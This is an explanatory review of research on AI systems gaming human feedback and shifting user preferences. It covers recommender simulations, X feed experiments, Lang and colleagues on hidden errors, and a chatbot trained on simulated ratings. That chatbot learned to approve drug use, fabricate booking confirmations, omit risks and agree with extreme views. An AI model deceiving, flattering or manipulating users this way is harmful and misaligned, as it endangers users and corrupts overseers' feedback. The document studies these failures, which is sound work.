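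| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designers consider correct | Someone has to pick that version, and serving it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person, each of whom must find the system at least as good as no system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The initial-reward objective can still reward influence, even though a system can't raise its score by changing a standard that the designers have already fixed. If Bob was a conspiracy theorist when they measured his preferences, the system will keep him one, and will pull him back if he starts to change his mind. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry, which moves him away from the preferences the system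 is serving. It then keeps him there, at −10 a step by his new preferences.

Carroll and colleagues associate standard reinforcement learning from human feedback with the final reward objective. Raters judge a response after reading it, when it has already affected them, so a model can gain from flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving out awkward information. The match is approximate, and the researchers also list this kind of training under myopic reward. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning are closer to real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

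ParetoUD is their own proposal. It first requires a policy π to satisfy

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward by the standards of θ. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other passing policy improves on for some version of the person without making it worse for another. This allows influence that every version of the person would accept. The two Bobs disagree so completely that nothing except inaction passes.

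These people are all invented, and the examples prove only that each objective can fail, not how often it would. Measuring people better wouldn't solve the problem, though, because the model already assumes that the designers know every reward function and how each action changes it. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without having settled whose preferences count, and AI assistants might do the same.

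### Raters who see only part of what happened

A system can also win undeserved approval without changing anyone's preferences, if the rater can't see everything it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT browsing the web. Users don't see the pages it read, but they can still press thumbs up.

In their model, a rater who sees observations o forms a belief B(s | o) about the sequence of events s that produced them. If G(s) is the true value of those events to the rater, the value that the rater assigns is

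Σ B(s | o) · G(s), summed over all the sequences s that might have occurred.

Standard training from human feedback treats this estimate as the true value and so favours whatever looks best to the rater.

In one example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages, and the rater sees only the log. Suppose the rater would score a visible failure at −5, a hidden failure at −10 and an untouched system at 0 (these numbers are invented). If the log shows no message, the assistant either hid a failure or never attempted the installation. A rater who gives probability p to a hidden failure therefore scores the silent log at −10p. If p is below 0.5, this is better than −5, and training favours hiding errors even though a hidden failure is the worst outcome. Successful installations produce the same log whether or not the assistant suppresses errors, so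 they don't discourage suppression. When Lang and colleagues trained agents in their own version of this problem, the agents switched between hiding errors and logging them exactly where the theory predicted.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another example, a package installs silently when all goes well, and a distrustful rater assumes the silence means the assistant skipped the job. Training then favours verbose logs that prove the work was done, even though the rater doesn't want them. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification and compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

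A policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with a reference policy, it makes the rater overestimate results by more on average and also looks better to the rater. It shows overjustification if it makes the rater underestimate results by less but achieves less of real value. The paper's main theorem compares a policy that looks best to the rater but isn't with one that is best but doesn't look it. If each sequence of events always produces the same observations, the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second.

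The theorem doesn't depend on careless raters. Lang and colleagues assume that people choose roughly in line with their expected values, an assumption they consider optimistic. The gap between how good the behavior looks and how good it is would close if the rater were an ideal reasoner who knew exactly which policy had produced the log, because such a rater would know how to interpret what was missing from it. Users can hardly know a chatbot's policy that well, especially when it changes with every round of training.

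Developers could instead try to model what the rater can see and correct for it. In three of four small test cases, this correction produced the best policy when ordinary training had not. But some information is missing from the feedback. In the installation example, a successful result looks the same whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so developers can't learn from any number of ratings how much the rater would mind the difference.

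### How far ahead training looks

The horizon of a training method is the number of future steps of reward it takes into account. It affects which kinds of influence pay. Suppose that a system earns 0.6 a step by serving a user's existing tastes. Shifting those tastes earns only 0.4 a step for the first three steps, while the user is still adjusting, and 0.9 a step afterwards. Over n steps, with n at least 3, serving earns 0.6n and shifting earns

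3 × 0.4 + 0.9 × (n − 3) = 0.9n − 1.5.

The totals are equal at n = 5, so shifting wins only when more than five steps count.

Many training methods have no fixed cut-off and instead multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With these numbers, serving is worth 0.6/(1 − γ) and shifting is worth (0.4 + 0.5γ³)/(1 − γ). Shifting is worth more when γ³ is greater than 0.4, or when γ is above about 0.74.

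Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a world with two reward functions, where nothing is random and the person cannot change back. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, maximizing real-time reward over a long enough horizon always involves changing the person. This is because the gain repeats at every later step and eventually outweighs the one-time loss of reward early on.

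Developers can't prevent all such influence by keeping horizons short, because some kinds increase reward immediately. Suppose the same system can also flatter the user, which gives a reward of 0.8 on the first step but only 0.5 on each later step, as the user grows tired of the flattery or notices that the advice is poor.

| Steps counted | Serving existing tastes | Shifting tastes | Flattering |
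|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 5.3 |

Flattery wins if one or two steps count, and shifting the user's tastes wins from six steps onwards. Serving the user's existing tastes clearly wins only at four steps. Different numbers in the example would widen this range or eliminate it, and a developer would have trouble finding it in practice because different kinds of influence raise feedback at different speeds.

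Clickbait follows the same pattern as flattery in this table, raising engagement now and reducing trust later. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A longer horizon helps because the later loss is counted too. But it also makes slower forms of influence learnable, since there are more steps in which later rewards can make up for early losses. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon reliably removes every incentive to influence people.

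Concealing a failure can increase the reward on the first step, because the rater judges the log or the booking message before learning the truth. If the truth never comes out, training over a longer horizon doesn't help either, because the hidden failure never lowers the rater's later feedback.

Chatbot training that relies on preference labels for single sessions has a short time horizon. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimized for users' well-being, argues that these labels put too much weight on making people feel better in the moment, often by agreeing with them and validating how they see the situation. The evidence for this is mixed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that a real preference model sometimes favoured replies that could disempower users, though not strongly.

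### From incentive to behaviour

The theorems describe optimal policies, which training rarely produces, so none of this proves that a trained system will manipulate anyone. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that this needn't produce an agent whose goal is reward. He reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that would reliably choose the reward if it had to choose between getting the reward and eating a pizza. Turner limits the argument to a family of methods that includes PPO, an algorithm often used to train chatbots. Its scope is disputed, and the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites an objection that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target.

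Turner's argument is a good reason not to assume that a chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings will scheme to get them. It does much less to rule out feedback gaming, because training reinforces flattery that gets higher ratings whether or not the model represents ratings. A user who gets bad advice from a flattering model is just as badly off if the flattery is only a learned habit. The distinction matters more for predicting the model's later behavior. If the company removes the rating button, a model with a habit of flattery may keep flattering, whereas a model that pursued ratings might stop and look for new ways to get them.

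Training also can't reinforce a manipulative strategy that the system never tries, and the system is much less likely to complete a slow strategy by chance than a quick one. Suppose an untrained system has a 1 in 100 chance of making a taste-shifting recommendation at any step, independently of the other steps. The strategy needs three of these recommendations in a row before it starts to increase reward, and the chance of that is one in a million. A system that stops after one or two has lost reward, so training will discourage it from trying again. A flattering reply that also turns up once in 100 attempts earns reward immediately, so training can reinforce it.

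Simulations support part of this. The chatbot experiments by Williams and colleagues started from a model with safety training and used random sampling to find better-scoring replies. The researchers did not assume that feedback gaming would emerge, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Their simulated conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the result covers only tactics that improve feedback quickly. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) provides some evidence of slower influence, reporting that a standard Q-learning recommender learned to change simulated users' preferences.

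A system could still learn long strategies if the company training it has enough data. Krueger and colleagues found that larger populations of learners failed their tests more often, which they attribute to a greater chance that some outlier does unusually well in the long run. Logs from millions of users might likewise contain accidental examples of almost any sequence. The exploration argument is therefore more reassuring about a small training run on single replies than about years of retraining on a popular product.

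### Influence that people would welcome

Another objection is that the theory treats ordinary influence as a threat. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any difference between how a person's reward function develops with the system and how it would have developed without it. By this definition, a maths tutor who gets a child interested in geometry and a therapy chatbot that helps someone stop dreading social events both influence people, but changing people is much of their purpose. Krueger and colleagues also say they wouldn't want to prevent changes of mind that come from good arguments or evidence.

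Some influence would occur even without an incentive for it. In a simulated recommender, *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) found that removing the incentive slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it, because users who were shown a topic more often came to like it more. A system might have to stop recommending things to avoid influencing preferences at all.

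The objection refutes any attempt to treat all influence as harm, and it shows that the mathematics alone can't identify manipulation. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story about Bob's same numbers could make the influence seem desirable. Suppose the system introduces him to exercise, which he hates at first and later loves. The scores could be the same as for the conspiracy theories, but most people would judge the two cases differently.

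*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting which policies a system may follow based on people's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about how their own preferences may change. A user might accept being pushed towards exercise but not towards conspiracy theories. This would help with cases the user has thought about in advance, although a system could presumably influence meta-preferences too.

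## Recommender systems as the precedent

Companies were optimizing recommender systems for engagement long before they trained chatbots. A recommender chooses which posts, videos or articles a person sees and in what order, largely by predicting which ones will get views, clicks or watch time. Critics accuse these systems of changing people as well as serving them. The accusation combines three claims: that ranking by engagement changes what people see, that it changes what they want or believe, and that systems have learned to change people because doing so raises engagement. Simulations mostly address the third claim, while field experiments address the first two, so evidence for one claim is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

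### Training a recommender to look ahead

Recommender systems have traditionally tried to satisfy users' current tastes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a growing trend towards optimizing long-term engagement, usually with reinforcement learning.

Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a typical recommender design in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. The system keeps a record of the user's recent behaviour, such as how many recommended articles in each category they clicked on in the last hour, six hours and day. It recommends one or more items, receives a reward if the user clicks or likes something, and updates the record.

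YouTube and Meta have led some of the work on these systems, which Carroll and colleagues say has produced significant gains in real-world performance. To achieve such gains, a system that looks further ahead may have learned to avoid clickbait that drives users away, to introduce users to subjects they would always have liked, or to change their tastes into ones that are easier to serve. All three raise engagement, so a company that looked only at its engagement figures couldn't tell them apart.

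### Simulated users whose tastes could move

Carroll and colleagues built a simulation in which they could observe tastes directly. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, and so is each item of content. The engagement from an item is the cosine of the angle between the two, so it is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposites. At each step the recommender picks one of six kinds of feed, each concentrated on a different part of the circle, and the user has to choose something from it. If s(x) is the share of item x in the feed and θ is the angle between x and the user's taste, the chance of choosing x is

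P(x) ∝ s(x) · exp(β · cos θ).

The number β measures how consistently users choose what they like best. The researchers made it depend on the user's taste, with a peak of 1 at 80° on the circle and a higher peak of 4 at 270°. If a feed contains equal amounts of everything, the formula implies an average engagement of about 0.45 a step for a user with β = 1 and 0.86 for a user with β = 4. A user at 270° therefore produces nearly twice as much engagement as one at 80° from the same feed, which creates the incentive.

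All users started with tastes near 130°. They expected future feeds to resemble the most common items in the current one, and they tended to adopt tastes that would make those feeds more enjoyable. With a recommender that chose at random, they mostly drifted towards 80°. The trained recommenders pushed them the other way. A recommender that counted only immediate reward did this mildly, while a long-horizon recommender, with a discount factor of 0.99, moved users far from their original tastes and gathered them in one small region of the circle.

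The researchers scored each recommender's choices by three standards, adding up the engagement over time:

| Tastes used to score the recommendations | Short-sighted recommender | Long-horizon recommender |
|---|---|---|
| The user's tastes at each step | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| The user's initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| The tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

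The long-horizon recommender earned 31% more engagement, but its recommendations scored slightly below zero when judged by the users' original tastes. Scores can be negative because an item that perfectly suits a user at 270° scores cos 140°, or about −0.77, by the same user's tastes at 130°.

Real platforms can't observe users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also tested whether a model could infer them from past interactions. They collected 10,000 histories of ten steps each, recording only the feeds and the choices, and trained a small neural network on three quarters of them. At each step the network estimates how likely each possible taste is, and the choice formula turns this estimate into a prediction of what the user will pick. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded choices. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers use the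 network to simulate a choice, add that choice to the history and repeat, then average over many runs. On histories not used in training, the network's estimates were nearly as good as those from a calculation given the exact rules for how tastes changed.

This learned model was accurate enough for a recommender to learn from it how to shift users' preferences. When the researchers trained a long-horizon recommender only on the model and then tested it on the original simulated users, it earned 6.40 in engagement but scored −1.24 by their initial tastes and −1.83 by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. So a system might learn to do this from a company's logs, without trying anything on a live user. The model was less reliable as a warning of such shifts. For the long-horizon recommender in the table, it predicted a score of 2.05 by the random-recommendation standard,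 but the true score was −1.09. It still correctly ranked that recommender below one trained with a penalty for shifting preferences.

Carroll and colleagues assumed that every simulated user's tastes would respond to the feed and that some tastes would be more profitable than others, so the simulation isn't evidence for either claim. They also gave users no way to leave. The simulation tested whether a standard training method would find the profitable tastes and how badly users would fare by their earlier standards. The researchers say they chose a setup in which a reinforcement learning system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings won't necessarily be like this.

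### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans apply Everitt and colleagues' causal diagrams to recommenders. They start from the point that a record of clicks leaves out the user's interests. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has the same record for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a variable for a user's hidden interests. These interests affect future clicks, and recommendations can change them.

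Under their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if its learned policy makes a different recommendation, in at least one situation, from the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. This makes precise the claim that a system learned to change people because doing so increased its reward. The definition excludes a recommender that changes its users by accident while giving them what they already like.

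In the simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns one point per click. There are five kinds of user. A "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two types. Whenever a left- or right-wing user sees an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on articles from their own side is multiplied by a polarization factor, which is random but above 1 on average. That chance is capped at 75%.

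The learned policy had three phases for left-wing users. It first showed them mostly centrist and left-wing articles, and their responses revealed which side they were on. In roughly the second quarter of the session, it showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. In the second half, it showed them mainly left-wing articles, which they were now much more likely to click on. Right-wing users got the reverse. The centrist user, whose preferences could not be changed, got mostly centrist articles throughout, which suggests that the policy showed the other users opposing articles because of the effect on their preferences. The same phases appeared with four kinds of user that had not been part of the training.

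How much this strategy gains depends heavily on the polarization factor. Suppose the factor is a fixed number p and the recommender already knows that it has a strong left user. If it starts with k right-wing articles and then shows only left-wing ones, it can expect

0.1k + (30 − k) · min(0.4 · pᵏ, 0.75) clicks.

With k = 0 this comes to 12. The table gives the best choice of k for some invented values of p.

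| Polarization factor | Right-wing articles shown first | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 0 | 12.0 |
| 1.05 | 12 | 14.1 |
| 1.10 | 7 | 18.0 |
| 1.20 | 4 | 19.9 |

If p is below about 1.026, showing even one opposing article loses more than it gains, so the recommender has no incentive to polarize the user. Whether a real recommender would have this incentive therefore depends on how large the effect is in practice, which Kasirzadeh and Evans could not determine because they chose the value of p themselves. They also chose the direction of the effect, based on earlier research in which large amounts of opposing content made some social media users more partisan.

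They compared the learned policy with a crude alternative that recommends at random for ten steps and then sticks with whichever source has the best click rate. It earned about as much. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept converging on the polarizing policy even though a gentler one was nearly as good. But it also means that a company in this position would lose little by using the simpler system. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, as ten random recommendations will include about three from the opposing side.)

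### Tastes that change without any incentive

A recommender can transform someone's tastes without having learned to do so. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a user's preferences and each item as arrows of length one, p and q, and measure how much the user likes the item by their inner product p·q, which runs from −1 to 1. After each recommendation the preferences move to

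p + η (p·q) q,

rescaled to length one, where η sets the speed of change. People move towards items they like and away from items they dislike.

Suppose a system recommends the same item every time. If a₀ is how much the user likes it at first and aₜ is how much they like it after t recommendations, then

1/aₜ² − 1 = (1 + η)^(−2t) · (1/a₀² − 1).

With a₀ = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a user's liking for the item rises from 0.1 to 0.25 after ten recommendations, 0.56 after 20 and 0.87 after 30. Dean and Morgenstern conclude that getting high ratings from such a user is almost trivial, since the system only has to find something they like slightly and keep recommending it. This requires no planning, and it would not count as user tampering if the system repeated the item for an unrelated reason, such as a small catalogue.

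Their model leaves out boredom, although they cite evidence that people soon tire of recommendations that are too similar. It is still a useful warning about field data. If users' tastes narrow on a platform and their engagement rises, the recommender may have learned to narrow those tastes, or it may only have kept showing users things they liked.

### What ranking does to a feed

In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered these posts and added others. For *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues asked some participants to run a browser extension that captured the first 100 posts they would see in each feed. The extension collected about 268,500 posts per feed.

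| | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |
| Average comments per post | 145 | 722 |
| Posts from news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The ranking algorithm showed people less than half as many posts from news outlets, and more from activists and entertainers. Even for Democrats, the conservative share of political posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3%.

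These figures can't show how much of the change comes from optimizing engagement. Gauthier and colleagues point out that the effects of X's algorithm depend on its owner's preferences, though they also cite a study that found the platform's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when it was introduced in 2016, under different ownership. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), however, reviews studies in which sensational, moralizing, toxic or hostile posts got more engagement, including a field experiment that established a causal link for toxic posts. It also cites work by Milli and others, who found that Twitter users felt angry or sad when they viewed the political tweets recommended to them.

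Results differ across platforms. Gauthier and colleagues summarise studies of YouTube and Google Search as finding little evidence for the popular idea of filter bubbles, in which an algorithm shows people more and more of what they already agree with. Those systems may still change the feed in other ways, and a study that only records recommendations can't measure how they affect the people who see them.

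### What it does to people

Gauthier and colleagues also ran an experiment on attitudes, randomly assigning 4,965 active US users to X's chronological or algorithmic feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed and the rest the algorithmic one, so the researchers could measure both the effect of switching the algorithm on and the effect of switching it off. The table gives both effects in standard deviations.

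| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All views on policy and current news combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

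Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome except partisanship and hostility, while switching it off had no significant effect on any of them. For example, 41% of the people who moved to the algorithmic feed had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

The asymmetry probably arose because people who moved to the algorithmic feed began following accounts it showed them, especially those of conservative activists, while people who left it kept the accounts they had already followed. A chronological feed can therefore still reflect the algorithm's earlier influence. The researchers checked this explanation by looking at the chronological feeds of people newly exposed to the algorithm, and found that the share of posts from conservative accounts was nine percentage points higher than for people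 who had never switched.

The best-known null result comes from the 2020 US election, when academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. The political content these users saw changed substantially and they spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes. Related experiments that reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources also detected no such effect. If Gauthier and colleagues are right about the mechanism, the change had already happened before these experiments began, so they came too late to detect it.

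That explanation is plausible but unproven for Facebook, where nobody has published a matching experiment that switches the algorithm on. Facebook's ranking may instead have had little political effect in the first place. Even on X, the people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as how much they dislike being steered. The effects on X seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats.

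Other experiments keep the algorithm on but change how it ranks posts. Piccardi and others used a browser extension on X to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed. Moving them down for ten days narrowed the gap between participants' feelings about the two parties by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, and moving them up had the opposite effect.

Stray and colleagues extended this method to Facebook, Reddit and X in a six-month study of 9,386 people around the 2024 US election. They tested five rankings. Two favoured compassionate, curious or well-reasoned posts, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. Two others replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about the parties or were likely to appeal to both sides. The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics. On average, the new rankings reduced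 the gap between participants' feelings towards the two parties by 1.5 points, making them warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. The researchers found no significant effect on empathy, well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence, and participants rated their experience of the platforms slightly worse.

The overall polarization index changed by 0.027 standard deviations, which is very small. With ten primary outcomes, one result near the 5% significance threshold could also have arisen by chance. But the estimates for all five rankings are in the same direction, and their average is close to the results of two earlier experiments. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a whole platform changed its ranking, because their extension couldn't alter feeds on phones and because creators would make different posts if the ranking rewarded them. This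 is reasonable, though their experiment couldn't test it.

These studies show that the default ranking leaves people slightly more hostile than some alternatives would, but they don't show how much of this comes from the pursuit of engagement. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) isolates that factor more directly. Its controlled experiment provides causal evidence that rewarding engagement and personalizing the ranking together increase polarization and the consumption of extreme content. The controlled setting makes the cause clearer, but it gives weaker evidence of how large the effect is on a real platform.

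The field results also cast doubt on one of the simulations. The polarizing strategy in Kasirzadeh and Evans's model works only if articles from the opposing side make people more partisan. In an earlier experiment, which Stray and colleagues discuss, Levy asked people to subscribe to news outlets they disagreed with, and this slightly reduced polarization. The ranking that added politically varied news also reduced it, by 0.044 standard deviations. News outlets may affect people differently from angry partisan posts, so these results don't fully refute the assumption. But a real recommender that copied the simulated strategy with ordinary news might lose clicks and make its users more moderate.

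Nearly all of these outcomes are political opinions or feelings, whereas the simulations concern tastes, meaning what people choose to click on. The closest field measurement of a change in taste is probably the finding that users of X's algorithmic feed followed more conservative activists. Even this is ambiguous, because users may have come to like these accounts after seeing so many of their posts, or the feed may have helped them discover accounts they were already inclined to like, which is what a recommender is supposed to do.

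### Whether real systems learned to do it

The field experiments measure the effects of ranking, but none tests whether a system chose posts because of their effect on the user's future tastes. To apply the definition of user tampering, researchers would need to compare the system's policy with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations couldn't change anyone. They can easily produce that second policy in a simulation by turning the effect off, but they can only approximate it on a live platform.

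When X's algorithmic feed was switched on, users became more engaged and their opinions shifted, but the shift didn't necessarily cause the engagement. The feed showed them more popular posts, which would raise engagement even if their opinions had stayed the same. The published results are compatible with three explanations for the conservative tilt: a deliberate decision, the way posts earn replies, and a long-horizon system that benefits from users' changed interests.

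In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the new rankings reduced active use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased use of X by 0.32 minutes. If X's ranking had already been the best possible way of keeping people on the platform, any change by outsiders should have reduced the time they spent there. The ranking was apparently not the best even at holding attention, which makes it harder to believe that it had learned a subtle long-term strategy for reshaping users. This is weak evidence, because X may optimize for something other than time, and a system can learn one harmful strategy while missing many ordinary improvements.

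A/B testing could also select for slow influence, but only if the tests last long enough. According to Stray and colleagues, industry experience suggests that users take around three months to adjust to a change in an algorithm. A two-week test would miss most of a slow shift in taste, so it could hardly select for one. Platforms that run longer tests are more likely to detect such shifts, but also more likely to be misled by them.

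Platforms could test whether recommenders have learned to change users because it is profitable. They could randomly assign users to a long-horizon or a short-horizon recommender for several months, then show both groups the same feed and compare their choices. If the long-horizon group had moved towards tastes that are more profitable to serve, that would be evidence of learned influence, especially if the difference disappeared when training ignored the later profits. Without a test like this, the claim rests on theory and on simulations that researchers designed so that changing users increases the recommender's reward, though companies may well know more than they have published.

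### From choosing posts to writing replies

The problem has almost the same structure in chatbots. A model of users learned from chat logs could be used for training in the same way as the one Carroll and colleagues built from feeds and choices, and it could contain the same exploitable regions. However, the effect sizes do not carry over, because a 1.5-point change in feelings about political parties is little guide to how much a companion chatbot could affect someone who talks to it every night.

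A chatbot has far more ways to influence people than a recommender system does. The simulated recommenders chose among six kinds of feed or three news sources, and a real one can only show what somebody has already made. If flattering or frightening posts do well, creators have to notice and produce more of them. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that creators do adapt to ranking algorithms, so part of the optimization on social media depends on people, who respond slowly and sometimes have scruples. Training a chatbot on feedback directly changes what it writes and can fit its words to one person's situation.

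A chatbot also gets better information than a recommender. It could ask Alice and Bob why they read an article. The simulated recommender took a quarter of its session to identify a user's politics, which someone might reveal to a chatbot in their first message.

A short horizon also protects less against a chatbot's flattery than against the polarizing strategy, because flattery can get a thumbs up immediately, while the polarizing strategy reduces clicks at first.

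Researchers can use a chronological feed or random recommendations as a natural baseline for recommenders, although the experiment on X showed that this comparison is imperfect. A conversation has no chronological version, so the nearest equivalent for a chatbot trained on user feedback is the same model before that training, talking to users who haven't already adapted to the later version.

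## Training chatbots on simulated user ratings

In the recommender simulations, each user was a short set of equations. Language models let researchers simulate something closer to a conversation, with one model playing the chatbot and another playing the user who rates it. Williams and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2024 and published it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They tested whether a well-behaved chatbot would learn to manipulate users if their ratings rewarded manipulation, and whether it would single out the users who could be manipulated.

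### One round of training

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. The researchers put it in four environments: a therapy app, a booking service, a chatbot that gives advice on risky acts, and a general assistant that answers political questions. Training repeats these steps:

1. The program picks starting situations from a stock of about 128,000 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote beforehand. The chatbot never sees the same one twice, so it can't succeed by memorizing replies.
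2. The chatbot replies. In the booking and advice environments, another language model plays the user and continues the conversation.
3. A language model takes the user's point of view and rates the replies from 1 to 10.
4. The program labels the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, as a stand-in for thumbs up and thumbs down. It ignores the rest.
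5. An algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights to make the good examples more likely and the bad ones less likely. The new version starts the next round.

The researchers continued training until the ratings levelled off, then studied the highest-rated version, the one a company would probably ship.

The ratings in step 3 are averages. A language model gives a probability to every possible answer, so if it puts 10% on a rating of 5, 30% on 6 and 60% on 7, the program records 6.5. The program can then rank replies that would all get a 7 if the model had to pick one number. Williams and colleagues didn't ask the models directly for a thumbs up or down because the models were very bad at giving such feedback only occasionally.

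Step 5 uses Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, or KTO, which Ethayarajh and others designed for data where each reply has only a good or bad label. Let r be the logarithm of how many times more likely the current model is to write a reply than a reference copy of the model is. Let z measure how far the current model has drifted from that copy on average. Leaving aside the weights that balance the two kinds of example, training tries to increase

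σ(β(r − z)) for a good example and σ(β(z − r)) for a bad one,

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. In most runs β was 0.1. Raising r − z from 0 to 10 then adds 0.23 to the score of a good example, but raising it from 20 to 30 adds only 0.07. The method takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge gains and losses against a reference point and care less about each further gain.

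The choice of training algorithm doesn't seem to matter much. In early experiments, the researchers simply trained the chatbot to imitate its best-rated conversations and got similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

The chatbot learns only from replies it produces, and a safety-trained model almost never encourages someone to take drugs. Repeated selection can still gradually lead it to do so. Suppose that replies vary along a bell curve in how indulgent they are, and that the simulated user always prefers the more indulgent one. The best-rated sixteenth are then about two standard deviations more indulgent than the average reply. If each round moves the average reply a quarter of the way towards them, and the spread stays the same, the average reply after eight rounds is about four standard deviations more indulgent than at the start. The original model would have written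 something at least that indulgent about once in 30,000 replies.

Real training is messier than this, but the results from Williams and colleagues fit the pattern. They saw harmful behaviour after a few rounds, and it became more extreme as training went on.

### What the chatbots learned

| Environment | Starting situations | Length in turns | What the simulated user rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
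|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 76,800 | 1 | Approval of a harmful wish | To encourage it |
| Booking | 12,800 | 2 | Hearing of no errors | To claim success or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice | 25,600 | 2 | Replies that felt good, especially after acting | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | 12,800 | 1 | Agreement with the user's ideology | To agree with extreme views |

In the main experiments, every simulated user was gameable. Each therapy user described one of 12 problems, such as gambling, smoking or violence, and wanted approval for giving in to it. The trained chatbot gave that approval. It told a chef recovering from heroin addiction that a small dose before a food critic's visit was a great idea. It also praised a pharmacist's plan to steal medication to pay for lottery tickets and advised her on how to avoid notice.

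In the booking environment, every attempt to book failed, and only the chatbot saw the error message. In one example, the original model admitted to a technical problem, while the trained model made up ticket details and a price. In another, the trained model told a couple that they had a table for their anniversary, even though the error message included an instruction not to give false information. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. At other times it continued as if there had been no error and asked for more details.

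In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll describes all the booking users as gameable in a sense, because none of them could check the chatbot's claims at the time. Lang and colleagues analysed this situation mathematically, showing that training favours hiding a failure that the rater can't see. Sceptical users are no better protected than gullible ones unless they contact the restaurant.

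In the advice environment, users were unsure whether to try something risky and hadn't asked for encouragement. After the chatbot replied, a language model estimated the probability that the user would go ahead, and the program decided at random, with that probability, whether they did. Users who went ahead enjoyed it, which could lead them to rate later replies more highly. The chatbot could therefore improve its ratings by getting users to act, and it learned to do this by leaving out the risks. When an organ-transplant patient asked whether it was safe to skip a dose of their anti-rejection drug, the chatbot told them to trust their gut and said that one dose wouldn't make much difference.

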